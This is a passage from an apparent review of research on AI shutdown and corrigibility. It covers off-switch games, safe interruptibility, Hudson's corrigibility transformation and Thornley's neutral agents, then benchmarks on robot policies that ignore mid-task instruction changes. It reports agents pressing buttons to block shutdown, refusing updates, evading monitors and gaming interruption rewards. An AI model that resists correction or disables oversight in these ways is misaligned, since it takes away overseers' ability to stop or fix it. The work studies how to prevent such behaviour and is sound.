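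Hudson shows the same difficulty on a grid. An agent heading for a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, its best plan is to press the button before crossing the tile. If they reward it for accepting, its best plan is to keep returning to the tile until it receives a request. They could also penalise pressing the button, but in a more complex environment they would have to list every way of preventing a request, and the agent might find one they had missed.

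### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead changed what the agent maximises. In their game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act without consulting the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance draws the value of the action, the human knows that value, and the robot knows only how likely each value is.

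In a simple hypothetical example, cockpit automation is about to continue an approach. With probability 0.9, continuing is worth +10. Otherwise something is wrong that the automation can't detect, such as a vehicle on the runway, and continuing is worth −50. Abandoning the approach is worth 0.

- Acting alone yields *0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4*.
- Deferring to a pilot who always decides correctly yields *0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9*.

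The extra 5 points come from the disasters the pilot prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the action might be good or bad for the human, and the human decides rationally, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off switch, which indifference couldn't provide. But the human's choice must depend on whether the action is good. If the stop were random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

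Pilots make mistakes, so let *e* be the chance that the pilot decides wrongly, whether the approach is good or bad. Deferring then yields

*0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 50 = 9 − 14e*

which is better than 4 as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 36%. A fairly poor pilot is still worth asking.

Suppose the automation puts the chance of a good approach at 0.999. Acting alone yields 9.94 and deferring yields *9.99 − 10.04e*, so the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Deferring to a pilot who is wrong one time in a hundred is now worse than acting alone, even though the pilot is no worse than before. At a probability of 1 the threshold is zero, and the automation is in the same position as the drone.

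The automation uses its own estimate in this calculation, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.9, the automation computes 0.999, and the pilot errs 5% of the time. The automation then acts alone and averages 4, although deferring to the pilot would have averaged 8.3. MCAS did no such calculation, but it was built as if its single sensor could not be wrong. Overconfidence is therefore a safety problem even in a machine with exactly the right goals, because it makes the machine more likely to reject a correction it needs.

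A constant error rate is a little unfair to pilots, who presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow an action of value *U* with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))*

where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* at 10, the pilot wrongly stops 27% of good approaches but allows fewer than 1% of the disastrous ones. Deferring to this pilot is worth about 6.5 when the chance of a good approach is 0.9, which still beats 4. At 0.999 it is worth about 7.3, and acting alone is worth 9.94. The automation now bypasses a pilot who would catch more than 99% of disasters, because nearly every intervention it expects is a mistake.

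That can be the right decision. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

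Two limits matter more for real systems. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide. Hudson's more basic objection is that the robot in the game already aims at the human's utility, and nobody yet knows how to build a machine that reliably does that.

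### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the robot can do best by sometimes bypassing the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code pays 0. Running it pays:

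| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, its question doesn't help the user work out which code the assistant has. A user on version 1.0 should then refuse, because the average payoff of approving is −1, and a user on 2.0 should approve, because the average is +2. Over all four combinations of version and code, the pair earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user can infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average rises to 7/4. The assistant now gets the +3 that the user on 1.0 had been giving up by refusing, though it sometimes gets −1.

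Telling the user more can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues built a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the user could see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy was always to ask. When the user could see the whole number, the best policy was to ask about one type of code and run the other immediately, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, allowing one extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

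If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. Problems can arise when it can report only some of its observations, as in a cockpit, where a warning light conveys a small part of what the automation has measured. Adding another light should help if the crew and automation both use it optimally, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would give the automation more reason to wait for the crew.

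### Ranking deference above the task

In both versions of the game, the machine defers only when deferring raises the expected payoff. Nayebi instead gives deference a separate reward that takes priority over the task reward.

The proposal starts from Nayebi's proof that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all the shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment that meets three conditions. First, the agent can shut itself down, and it receives zero reward from then on. Second, it can rewire its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Third, some outcomes that people regard as catastrophic still give a small positive reward.

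Nayebi's agent therefore has five rewards. In order of priority, they are for waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, sending only true messages, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each has a weight large enough that the lower ones cannot outweigh it. In the cockpit case, every outcome is worth between −50 and 50 points, so with a task weight of 1 the task can change the total by at most 100 points. The first reward has a weight of 203, and the next three have weights just above 100. The first reward is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching off, so acting alone instead of waiting loses the agent 406 points on that reward. These weights meet Nayebi's conditions in the most favourable case.

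The automation then waits even if it is 99.9% sure, and the odd effects of private information disappear. But it also waits for a pilot who is nearly always wrong. In the cockpit example, *9 − 14e* turns negative once *e* passes about 64%, and switching the automation off would then be better than letting it defer to that pilot. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes a vigilant human, meaning one who switches the machine off whenever acting would be worse in expectation.

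Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has arbitrarily modified will ever violate the requirements. It is feasible, however, to audit the agent over a limited number of steps.

### How interruptions become training data

Unlike the agent described so far, which knows its options and calculates, a learning agent has to find out what its actions are worth, and interruptions can distort what it learns. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced work on this problem by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. Newspapers called the work Google's big red button, but building a button is easier than what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to do, which was to design an agent that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

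Whether an agent absorbs interruptions depends on its learning rule. Take two standard rules, Sarsa and Q-learning. Both keep an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and a new situation *s′*, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Sarsa: *r + γ Q(s′, a′)*, where *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next.
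- Q-learning: *r + γ max Q(s′, ·)*, the value of the best action available next.

Here *γ* discounts later rewards, and in this example it is 1. A warehouse cart can take a short corridor or a long way round, which gives a reward of 6. Halfway down the corridor, carrying on gives 10 and turning back gives 0. An operator makes the cart turn back half the time because people are working there. Sarsa averages over what happened next, including the times the cart was turned back, so it assigns entering the corridor a value of 5 and the cart learns to go the long way round. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is still to carry on, so it assigns entering a value of 10. The cart then keeps using the corridor, and the operator keeps turning it back when necessary.

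The Sarsa cart has learned to avoid its operator even though it has no representation of one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safe in their sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too. Their proof requires a limit on how often interruptions occur, because the cart must sometimes complete the corridor to learn the value of doing so.

The result depends on treating an interruption as a forced change of action. If an interruption instead ends the run and loses the reward, the loss enters through *r* and *s′*, and Q-learning learns from it as from any other bad outcome. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that suspending learning while someone holds the button down may not help either, because the agent can still end the trial with less reward. It proposes switching the agent to a simulated world during an interruption, where it continues to collect reward while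 a person controls the real machine. This protects the agent's score by giving it false observations, which seems a poor way to control any system that could notice they are false.

A policy frozen before deployment is different because nothing that happens in service changes it. An operator could stop such a cart repeatedly without teaching it to take the long way round. The presence or absence of interruptions can shape the policy only during training. But freezing doesn't remove the incentive in the drone example. A frozen policy that predicts the consequences of its actions could block a stop the first time one threatened its goal.

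Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) soon turned the problem into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid environments, each with a performance measure hidden from the agent. In the shutdown task, one tile on the way to the goal may halt the agent, and a button off the route disables that tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the tile halts the agent in half of the episodes, an uninterrupted run by the direct route scores 42, and the detour to the button scores 38. If a halted run scored nothing, the direct route would average 21, so the detour would lose the agent 4 points in an uninterrupted run but raise its average by 17. To offset this incentive, the designers would have to give the agent between 34 and 42 points for each halt.

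Leike and colleagues reported that A2C and Rainbow, two leading learning agents of the time, could not solve the environments satisfactorily. That finding is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns small networks trained from scratch, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same environments with language-model agents.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's proposal aims to convert almost any goal into one that accepts correction through a designated channel, without making the agent worse at its task. Its first step looks like a mistake because it gives the agent a way to refuse without penalty.

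1. Every action gets a second part, a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent carries it out. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent no longer gains by spending effort on other ways to block updates.
2. For each possible action, the agent predicts how much reward it would eventually earn under the original goal if it refused updates.
3. That prediction becomes the reward. The agent receives it on choosing the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards.
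4. The agent gets the same reward if it chooses to accept updates, plus a small bonus.

In symbols, the new reward is

*R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ · 1[i = 1]*

where *a_0* is the action with refusal and *a_1* is the same action with acceptance. *Q_G(s, a_0)* is the predicted value of refusing under the original goal *G*, assuming the agent goes on pursuing *G* afterwards. The last term adds the bonus *δ* when the agent accepts.

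In the compensation example, the goal is worth 10, a stop comes half the time, and pressing a blocking button first lowers the agent's utility by 1. Let the bonus be 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept stops | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse stops | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept stops | 9 | 9.5 |

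The best action is now to go directly and accept any stop. The bonus also avoids the problem with compensation. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a stop, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

The result most relevant to a pilot is Hudson's proof that, under the transformed goal, the chance of being interrupted partway through an action never changes what the agent chooses. By the time a pilot takes over, the agent has already received its reward for the manoeuvre, so it loses nothing. A second theorem shows that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every goal with this property must reward the choice of action and not its actual outcome. The transformed goal's reward still depends on predicted outcomes, so the agent keeps pursuing the task.

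Nayebi's impossibility proof covers agents that add up rewards over time. Hudson's agent considers only the reward for its present choice, which arrives before tampering could increase it, so Hudson's result doesn't contradict the proof.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The original goal places no value on the agent's own goals. If it rewarded the agent for keeping its current goal, the transformation wouldn't remove that.
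- The agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Hudson needs this for the claim that performance doesn't suffer, and thinks that exceptions would mostly favour the corrigible agent, since people would cooperate with it more readily.
- Blocking an update must cost at least a little. If cutting a wire were completely free, the agent would have no reason not to cut it.
- The prediction in step 2 must be good. An error there changes what the agent does as well as whether it accepts correction.

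An engineer might also object to the first step, because an aircraft would be hard to certify if its autopilot could lawfully refuse a disconnect command. The method also protects only designated channels. In Hudson's first experiment, the intended behaviour includes disabling a shutdown tile that isn't a designated channel.

That experiment placed two shutdown tiles between the agent and its goal. Each triggered a shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed the button for that tile. The agent could refuse the shutdown from one designated tile. Hudson trained five kinds of agent, with 64 runs of each. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum possible. No other kind exceeded 10%. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button for the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, as expected from the incentive argument.

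Another failed prediction concerned agents that received 128 points for accepting a shutdown, four times the value of the goal. Their best plan was to keep stepping on the tile until it stopped them, but they walked on to the goal and mostly refused shutdown on the way. All five kinds of agent had first practised on demonstrations in which the agent refused shutdown, so the other kinds' high refusal rates may partly reflect a habit that later training didn't remove. Even in a two-room grid, what a network learns can differ a good deal from what its objective rewards.

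In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused about 95% of these updates. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit on average, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. They also picked a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of updates. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96% of updates accepted, but only 74% were accepted where fruit was scarce. Hudson also put the idea into prompts for language models, which then tried far less often to disable or evade a monitor.

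### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would remove the incentive at an earlier point. Thorstad sets out the theorem that motivates the proposal. Thornley assumes that an agent with a shutdown button has preferences that are orderly in several standard ways, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

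To remove the incentive to resist shutdown, Thornley proposes agents that prefer one possible future to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent prefers delivering two parcels in an hour to delivering one in an hour, but has no preference between an hour of deliveries and a day of them. Since a shutdown shortens its future, the agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid it.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained gridworld agents to behave in roughly this way. They measured *neutrality*, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length of run:

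*Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)*

If a run has two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0, and one that chooses each half the time scores 1. A second measure, *usefulness*, is the share of the available coins that the agent collects given the length of its run. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short run can yield 1 coin, and pressing a button allows a longer run that yields 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet scores perfectly because it collects everything available at either length. The loss can be arbitrarily large. He compares the agent to someone who argues that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that not paying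 makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness, and Thorstad reads them as giving up some competence to get the shutdown behaviour. A defender could add that the loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs, which is exactly where designers want it to be passive. That trade is reasonable for an agent that might disable its own off switch, but bad for automation that manages fuel, because part of its job is to keep the flight going. Hudson adds that the method can lead an agent to treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. When the agent compares long futures, it ignores how unlikely they are, so it may prepare for a future that it almost certainly won't have.

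Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that agents would resist. His dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. According to Thorstad, a request to stop would change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. If the agent also cares about people's wishes, it will no longer regard tampering with the button as neutral.

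The cockpit example can test the first of these replies, and it shows that a request to stop works only if the automation already has enough doubt about continuing. Suppose the pilot errs 5% of the time and asks the automation to stop. If the automation had put the chance of disaster at 10%, the request raises it to 68%, and continuing is now worth about −31, so the automation stops. If it had started at 0.1%, the request raises the chance to only 1.9%, and continuing is still worth about +8.9, so the automation carries on even though it updated correctly.

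The second reply requires an agent that cares about human wishes. Thornley argues that fully aligned agents would be difficult to create, and that an aversion to tampering would be difficult to train by hand. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of full alignment without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He notes that his dog doesn't always obey him but isn't going to eat him. This is a fair point about catastrophes, which are his subject, but it helps less with a late runway change, where the stakes look ordinary and the request comes with no such warning.

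He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations their training never covered. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any objective that would have performed perfectly on the training examples. For each objective that favours shutting down in a new situation, they construct an equally likely variant by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, this variant favours staying on. More such states give more variants, so most of the candidate objectives favour staying on.

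Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, and trained models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He concedes a more modest worry, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. How far a model generalises then depends on whether its training contained anything similar, which the theorem doesn't address.

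## Why trained robot policies miss a change of goal

A robot can learn two tasks well and still fail to switch from one to the other, because its training never required a switch. This failure doesn't require an incentive to resist correction. Most of the robots researchers have tested for it learned by copying recorded movements, so they have no score that following a new instruction would lower.

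### One goal per episode

Many of these robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of motor commands. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on demonstrations of particular tasks until its commands match the demonstrated movements. Each demonstration normally keeps the same instruction from beginning to end.

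Suppose the demonstrations show an arm picking up a red cup on its left 50 times and a blue cup on its right 50 times. Before the arm moves, the camera image is the same in all 100, so the network needs the instruction to predict the direction. Once the arm is halfway to the red cup, the image alone is enough, because every demonstration containing that view continues to the red cup. A network can therefore match the demonstrations perfectly by using the instruction at the start and only the image after that. If somebody says "the blue cup" when the arm is halfway to the red one, the network receives a combination of image and instruction that appeared in no demonstration, so the demonstrations don't determine how it should respond.

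Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, put a number on this with conditional mutual information:

*I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)*

Here *H(A | S)* is the uncertainty about the next action *A* for someone who knows only the state *S*, and *H(A | S, L)* is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the instruction *L*. In the cup example, the difference is 1 bit before the arm moves, because the instruction decides between two equally likely actions. Halfway to the red cup it is 0 bits, because the state already determines the next action. Chen, Tian and colleagues estimated this difference from the behaviour of several policies and found that it correlated strongly with how often a policy switched successfully.

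They also measured switching directly on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene. Three policies each completed more than 90% of the tasks when the instruction stayed the same. The researchers then switched the instruction at various points to each of the other tasks. After the switch, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 25% of the time, MolmoACT 30%, and Physical Intelligence's widely used π0.5 40%.

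### How this differs from goal misgeneralization

In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not train the agent to pursue one goal rather than the other.

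Like the CoinRun agent's failure, the cup robot's begins with an ambiguity that training never resolved. But the CoinRun agent had no input for specifying a goal, so it could not have missed an instruction. The cup robot has that input and follows it at the start of a task, but the input loses influence as the arm moves.

The two faults should also look different. An agent with a misgeneralized goal competently reaches the wrong place, whereas a robot that misses a change of goal may close its gripper on the air between two cups. The faults overlap when a robot is told to switch to the blue cup but neatly picks up the red one. That robot has arguably learned the goal of finishing whatever its arm appears to be doing. The rate at which robots complete the wrong task after a change of goal is therefore useful evidence about what they have learned.

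### Switching partway through a movement

*DERAIL* (2026) tests five policies on LIBERO-Goal. The arm starts one of the ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and after 10, 15, 20 or 25 control steps the instruction changes to one of the other nine, such as turning on the stove. At each switching point, each policy gets one trial for every ordered pair of tasks, or 90 trials. At 20 steps a second, the latest switch comes only 1.25 seconds into the movement. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm completed the new task. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are *world-action models*, which learn both to predict how a scene will change and to act in it.

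| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

Leftover commands don't explain the decline. These policies plan several movements at a time, but when the instruction changed, the researchers discarded any movements the arm had not yet carried out. They also cleared the memory of any policy that had one.

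A second benchmark, built on the CALVIN simulator, has four tasks: lifting a red, pink or blue block, and pressing a button. Each trial begins with the arm partway along a scripted path towards one of them. When the arm had covered 30 to 50% of that path, π0.5 completed the new task in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate fell to 5.8% when the arm had covered 50 to 70%, and to 0.8% when it had covered 70 to 90%.

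In those trials π0.5 received only the new instruction, and the only trace of the old task was the position of the arm. This is good evidence that the policy was ignoring the instruction rather than resisting it, since it had no earlier command to protect.

The researchers also tested whether a policy would obey an order to stop. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short recordings in which the arm held its position under the instruction "remain still", mixed with ordinary demonstrations. Then they let the policy begin each of the ten tasks and gave the order after 5 to 25 steps. The gripper travelled 7.9 centimetres on average over the next 20 steps, which was the length of the training recordings. After 100 steps it had travelled 41 centimetres, and in all 50 trials it ended at least 10 centimetres from where it had been when the order arrived. The test covers only one policy. Because every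 order came after the arm had started moving, the test also doesn't show how much of the movement was due to the timing.

### A smaller loss in CALVIN-MAX

Performance fell much less in *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), which revised instructions during CALVIN's standard test, in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. To separate the effect of timing from the difficulty of the new task, the study compares two runs that are identical until the affected instruction begins. In one, the robot receives the revised instruction at that point. In the other, it starts on the original instruction and receives the revision while moving.

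Across ten policies, success on the new task averaged about 92% when the instruction came at the start and 82% when it came mid-movement. The average loss was 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 16.4. Four policies lost between 14 and 25 points, and the other six lost less than 9.

This result is exploratory because it lies outside the tests that Pakdamansavoji fixed in advance. It rests on 230 trials spread over the ten policies, and no single policy's loss was statistically significant. The study's main tests covered other disturbances, with 1,526 cases for each policy. In those tests, a change in what the robot sees, such as camera noise, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when it arrived mid-movement, probably because the arm had already covered part of the distance and had less left to do with a bad view. After a change of goal, the arm may already have moved in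 the wrong direction.

Only 4 of the 38 failed trials ended with the robot completing the old task. In five other trials, it completed the old task and then the new one, which the benchmark counts as a success. If a pilot told the automation to abandon a descent and the aircraft descended before climbing, the pilot would not call that a success.

### Why the two results differ

The design of the networks is unlikely to be the main reason, because π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both did far better in CALVIN-MAX than in *DERAIL*. On the CALVIN-based benchmark in *DERAIL*, π0.5 succeeded on 23.3% of the earliest switches and OpenVLA-OFT on 11.3%. In CALVIN-MAX, π0.5 completed 91.7% of the revised tasks (22 of 24) and OpenVLA-OFT completed 73.9%.

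These were copies of the same models, fine-tuned separately on very different data. The copies in DERAIL learned the four tasks from 200 scripted demonstrations that all began near one standard pose and ran straight to the target. The copies in CALVIN-MAX learned from CALVIN's own dataset, which people recorded by operating the arm freely and moving from one activity to the next. In such recordings, the arm often starts a task with its gripper near the wrong block, whereas in the scripted demonstrations a gripper near a block almost always means the arm is about to pick that block up.

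The timing of the switch probably contributes too. The latest switches in DERAIL come when the arm has covered 70 to 90% of its path, whereas a change in CALVIN-MAX arrives by default when the gripper first comes within 6 centimetres of the object, typically near the middle of the instruction. But timing can't account for the whole gap, since π0.5 failed more than three-quarters of even the earliest switches in DERAIL. A shortage of time after the switch can't fully explain it either. DERAIL's CALVIN-based trials allowed 180 steps after the switch, fewer than most CALVIN-MAX trials would have had left, but its LIBERO trials allowed 300 and π0.5 still fell to 34.4%.

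Training data is therefore the most likely cause, although no experiment has varied the data alone while holding the tasks, timing and time limit constant across the two benchmarks. If training data is the cause, a policy's ability to switch goals depends on how its developers collected their demonstrations, and a high score on fixed tasks is weak evidence of that ability.

In these studies, most failed switches ended with the robot completing no task, which counts against the idea that these policies have a firm wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. In DERAIL, the robot completed some other task in 17.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's failed switches, 17.0% of π0's and 14.6% of π0.5's, but in at most 3.1% for the two world-action models. In CALVIN-MAX, the figure was 4 in 38, or about 11%. The rate was higher for π0 close to the old target, where 31% of failures ended in another completed task. A robot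 can also drift towards the old object without finishing the task, so these counts understate the old object's influence.

### Where the instruction loses its influence

A policy might miss a new instruction because the words never register, or because they register but don't affect the movement. Several experiments separate these possibilities by changing the instruction before the arm moves, so that the policy can't infer the goal from the robot's position.

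*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that places robots in familiar scenes and asks for a different task that is also possible there. The policy π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of trials, it completed the task it had been trained to do in that scene.

Lack of skill explains only part of this. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object the robot had practised on and left the rest of the scene and the instruction unchanged. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could already do many of the requested tasks, but the familiar object had drawn it away from them.

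With no instruction at all, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard LIBERO tasks on average, but only 10.2% of those in LIBERO-Goal. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so the opening view doesn't reveal which one to do and the policy has to read the instruction. This helps explain why π0.5 could switch so well at step 10 in DERAIL and so poorly at step 25. The scene gave no clue to the task at first, but the arm did once it had moved.

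A further experiment in DERAIL narrows the visual cue to a gripper beside a bowl, which was enough to set off the rest of the grasp. The researchers started OpenVLA-OFT partway towards a bowl with the instruction "remain still", and it lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked everything in the camera images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17. When they froze the images at the starting view, which hid the gripper's approach, it never lifted the bowl.

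A trained robot policy can encode a new instruction and still pursue the old goal. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked four policies for a different visible object in familiar LIBERO scenes. The policies went to the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and to the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of two of the policies identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish what causes the failure, because a classifier can find information that the policy doesn't use.

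DERAIL traces the loss to the action section of π0.5. The model's language section combines the words with the images, and the action section turns the result into movements. The researchers held the image fixed, gave the model four different instructions in turn, and measured how far apart its internal states were, first early in a reach for a wine bottle and again when the gripper was close to it. Close to the bottle, the separation in the language section was still 95% of its early value, but at the last stage of the action section it was only 19%. A second reach showed the same pattern, though two reaches are limited evidence about the whole model.

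On this account, the scene decides what the robot does and the instruction has too little influence. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, show that an instruction can also make the robot do the wrong task. They tested a fine-tuned π0.5 in 381 trials with altered instructions or rearranged objects. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials and did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%. The familiar behaviour usually belonged to the original task, but in 15% of all trials the new wording led the robot to another task from the demonstrations, which nobody had asked for. They conclude that an instruction retrieves a memorised movement, which the robot then adjusts by sight.

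To test the causal link, researchers replaced the internal state that π0.5's action section reads with one computed for a different task. In 109 of 200 trials the arm ended nearer to that other task's object, which never happened in 200 trials without the replacement. The same replacement in a second model, GR00T N1.7, redirected the arm in 121 of 200 trials. Neither model completed the substituted task, perhaps because the replacement also removed its live view of the scene. Still, the experiment shows that the action section will follow a sufficiently different internal state, which an ordinary change of instruction often doesn't produce.

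### Amplifying the instruction

Two methods aim to make a policy respond to a command it is ignoring, without retraining it. They compare what the policy would do with and without the new instruction, then exaggerate the difference.

Fang and colleagues call their version counterfactual action guidance:

*a = a_0 + ω (a_L − a_0)*

Here *a_L* is the movement the policy proposes when given the instruction, and *a_0* is the movement it proposes from the images alone. Setting *ω* to 1 changes nothing, and a higher value gives the instruction more weight. With *ω* at 1.5 and a separate vision-only network supplying *a_0*, π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. Raising *ω* too far made the movements inaccurate.

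Counterfactual action steering, the method in DERAIL, compares the new instruction with the tasks most likely to interfere with it:

*a_final = a_new + λ Σ (a_new − a_h) / d_h*

The sum runs over the tasks *h* whose demonstrated paths pass close to the gripper's current position. *a_h* is the movement the policy would make if given task *h*, and *d_h* is the gripper's average distance from the nearest points on that task's paths. The closer the gripper is to an old path, the harder the method pushes away from it. When only one task interferes, the formula is the same as Fang and colleagues', with *a_h* in place of *a_0* and *ω* equal to 1 + *λ/d_h*.

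Suppose the gripper is near the red cup when the instruction changes to blue, and count movement towards the blue cup as positive. Told "blue", the policy still drifts 1 millimetre towards the red cup, so *a_new* is −1. Told "red", it would move 4 millimetres, so *a_h* is −4. With *λ/d_h* at 0.6, the highest value that the researchers allowed in simulation, the corrected movement is

*−1 + 0.6 × (−1 + 4) = +0.8*

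and the arm turns towards the blue cup. The policy's response to "blue" was in the right direction compared with its response to "red", but it was too weak to reverse the movement.

Steering raised π0.5's success on the CALVIN-based benchmark from 5.8% to 54.6% when the goal changed with the arm 50 to 70% of the way to the old target. The gains were smaller for the latest switches on that benchmark, from 0.8% to 14.2%, and on LIBERO-Goal at step 25, from 34.4% to 44.4%. On a physical arm running π0, the latest switches from a blue block to a red one succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with steering and 2 of 20 without.

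The size of these gains supports the diagnosis of ignoring, because multiplying the instruction's effect can help only if it has some effect. For the same reason, the method must fail when the policy proposes the same movement for both cups, since *a_new − a_h* is then zero and so is the correction. The researchers found states in which the movements for four different instructions were nearly the same.

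Steering also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and demonstrations of each. A simpler version compares the new instruction only with the old one. It raised π0's success on the middle range of switches from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method. The simpler version may be more practical for a robot whose possible tasks nobody can list in advance.

### Training on changes of goal

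Amplification works around a gap in the training data, and several groups have tried to fill it. Chen, Tian and colleagues generate demonstrations in which the goal changes partway:

1. They use their information measure to find states where the instruction barely affects the policy's movements.
2. For each one, they choose a state from a demonstration of another task at a matching stage, such as before the grasp.
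3. A motion planner joins the two, and the joined movement becomes a training example for the new instruction.
4. The retrained policy attempts more switches, and they train it again on the ones that succeed.

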